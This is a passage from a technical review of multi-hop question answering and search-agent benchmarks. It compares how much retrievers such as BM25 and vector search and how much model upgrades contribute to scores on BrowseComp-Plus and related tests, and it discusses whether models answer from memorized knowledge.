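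Longer chains were much harder. For three-hop questions, the retriever found the complete chain 41.6% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the next best system. For four-hop questions, every system was below 7%. A limit of five passages is strict for these questions, since four of the five have to be right.

The same model gave exact answers 44.1% of the time when reading this retriever's passages, 8.6 points more than when reading those found by Search-R1, so the difference must come from what each system found.

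### Changing the model and the retriever separately

BRIGHT and BrowseComp-Plus test harder kinds of search. BRIGHT measures how well a system finds relevant passages in fields such as biology, economics and robotics. A passage may be relevant because it explains the principle behind a question rather than because it covers the same topic, so shared words don't reliably indicate relevance. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) uses both benchmarks to test agents that search the documents with ordinary command-line tools instead of an index, so they can look for exact strings.

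*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts 830 very difficult questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The original test lets each system search the live web, so a better score may come from the search engine. The new version gives every system the same 100,195 documents. Student annotators spent over 400 hours checking that these documents contained the evidence, and the researchers added misleading documents found by searching the web for parts of each question. Each question has about six supporting documents on average.

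The table shows the percentage of correct answers with two retrievers, BM25 and a vector search using Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | BM25 | Vector search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |

Changing the retriever added 14 to 22 points, while replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with BM25 and 35 with vector search. Part of the difference between the models is that GPT-5 searched more often, making 22 or 23 searches per question compared with nine or ten for GPT-4.1. Better retrieval also slightly reduced the number of searches.

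Models trained on easier multi-hop questions still score low on this test. A 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scored 3.9% with BM25 retrieval, and *CAFE* (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 4.4% to 7.7%.

More recent systems have nearly solved the benchmark, even with word matching. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) started from a system in which GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% with BM25, and added a step before the model begins its own research. The step splits the question into clues, searches for each one, and ranks all the results against the full question. It raised GPT-5.5's score to 90.5%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 68.1% to 79.0%, and DeepSeek-v4-pro's from 71.4% to 76.9%. The step also uses an extra ranking model, so splitting the question may not account for the whole gain.

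A better model accounts for only part of the rise from GPT-5's 55.9% with BM25 to GPT-5.5's 83.1%. In the 2025 test, the models saw only the first 512 tokens of each document, while the newer system could open a document and read further. For 13.5% of the questions, cutting the documents to 512 tokens removed the answer from every document that had contained it.

The best retriever depends on the task. *T-Search* (2026) kept the rest of the system the same and found that BM25 did best on two benchmarks but less well on BrowseComp-Plus. BM25 matches words, which puts it at a greater disadvantage across languages. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), which uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus in 12 languages, GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.5% with BM25 and 11.9% with the Qwen vector search. A retriever can also use more information than the query. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents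 -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes AgentIR-4B, which reads the model's current reasoning along with its query. A short query for "the founder" would then come with an explanation of which founder is meant.

These scores also depend on a fairly small collection built around the questions. *CORE* (2026) describes a version that uses 553 million web documents collected independently of the benchmark, which is closer to a real web search.

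### Does the model already know the answer?

A strong model may not need the retrieved passages to answer a multi-hop question. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue all use Wikipedia, which is in most language models' training data. In the HippoRAG 2 comparison, the reader model reached more than half of its best score on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue with no documents.

Testing one model with different retrievers helps separate the effect of looking facts up from the effect of facts the model has already learned. GPT-5 scored 14 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus with vector search than with BM25, and the proportion of supporting documents it found rose from 61.7% to 79.0%. Its weights were the same in both tests, so memorized facts can't explain the gain. Comparisons between models can't rule out this explanation, because a newer model may have learned more of the answers.

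Questions about events after a model's training also prevent it from answering from memory, but only until developers train the next model on newer text. Questions about invented facts stay useful for longer. In *ImplicitHop*, models correctly answered 4–29% of six-hop questions when the facts in the prompt had invented names and 36–71% when they had real ones. Remembered facts probably account for much of this gap, though unfamiliar names may also make the reasoning harder, as they seemed to in *MemoReason*.

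Invented facts are also useful in training. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on puzzles and simple texts about fictional worlds. The models then did better on real multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, even though the training couldn't have taught them the answers. The paper concludes that they had learned to combine facts. That is the most likely explanation, but practice at giving short answers in the expected form could also have raised their scores.
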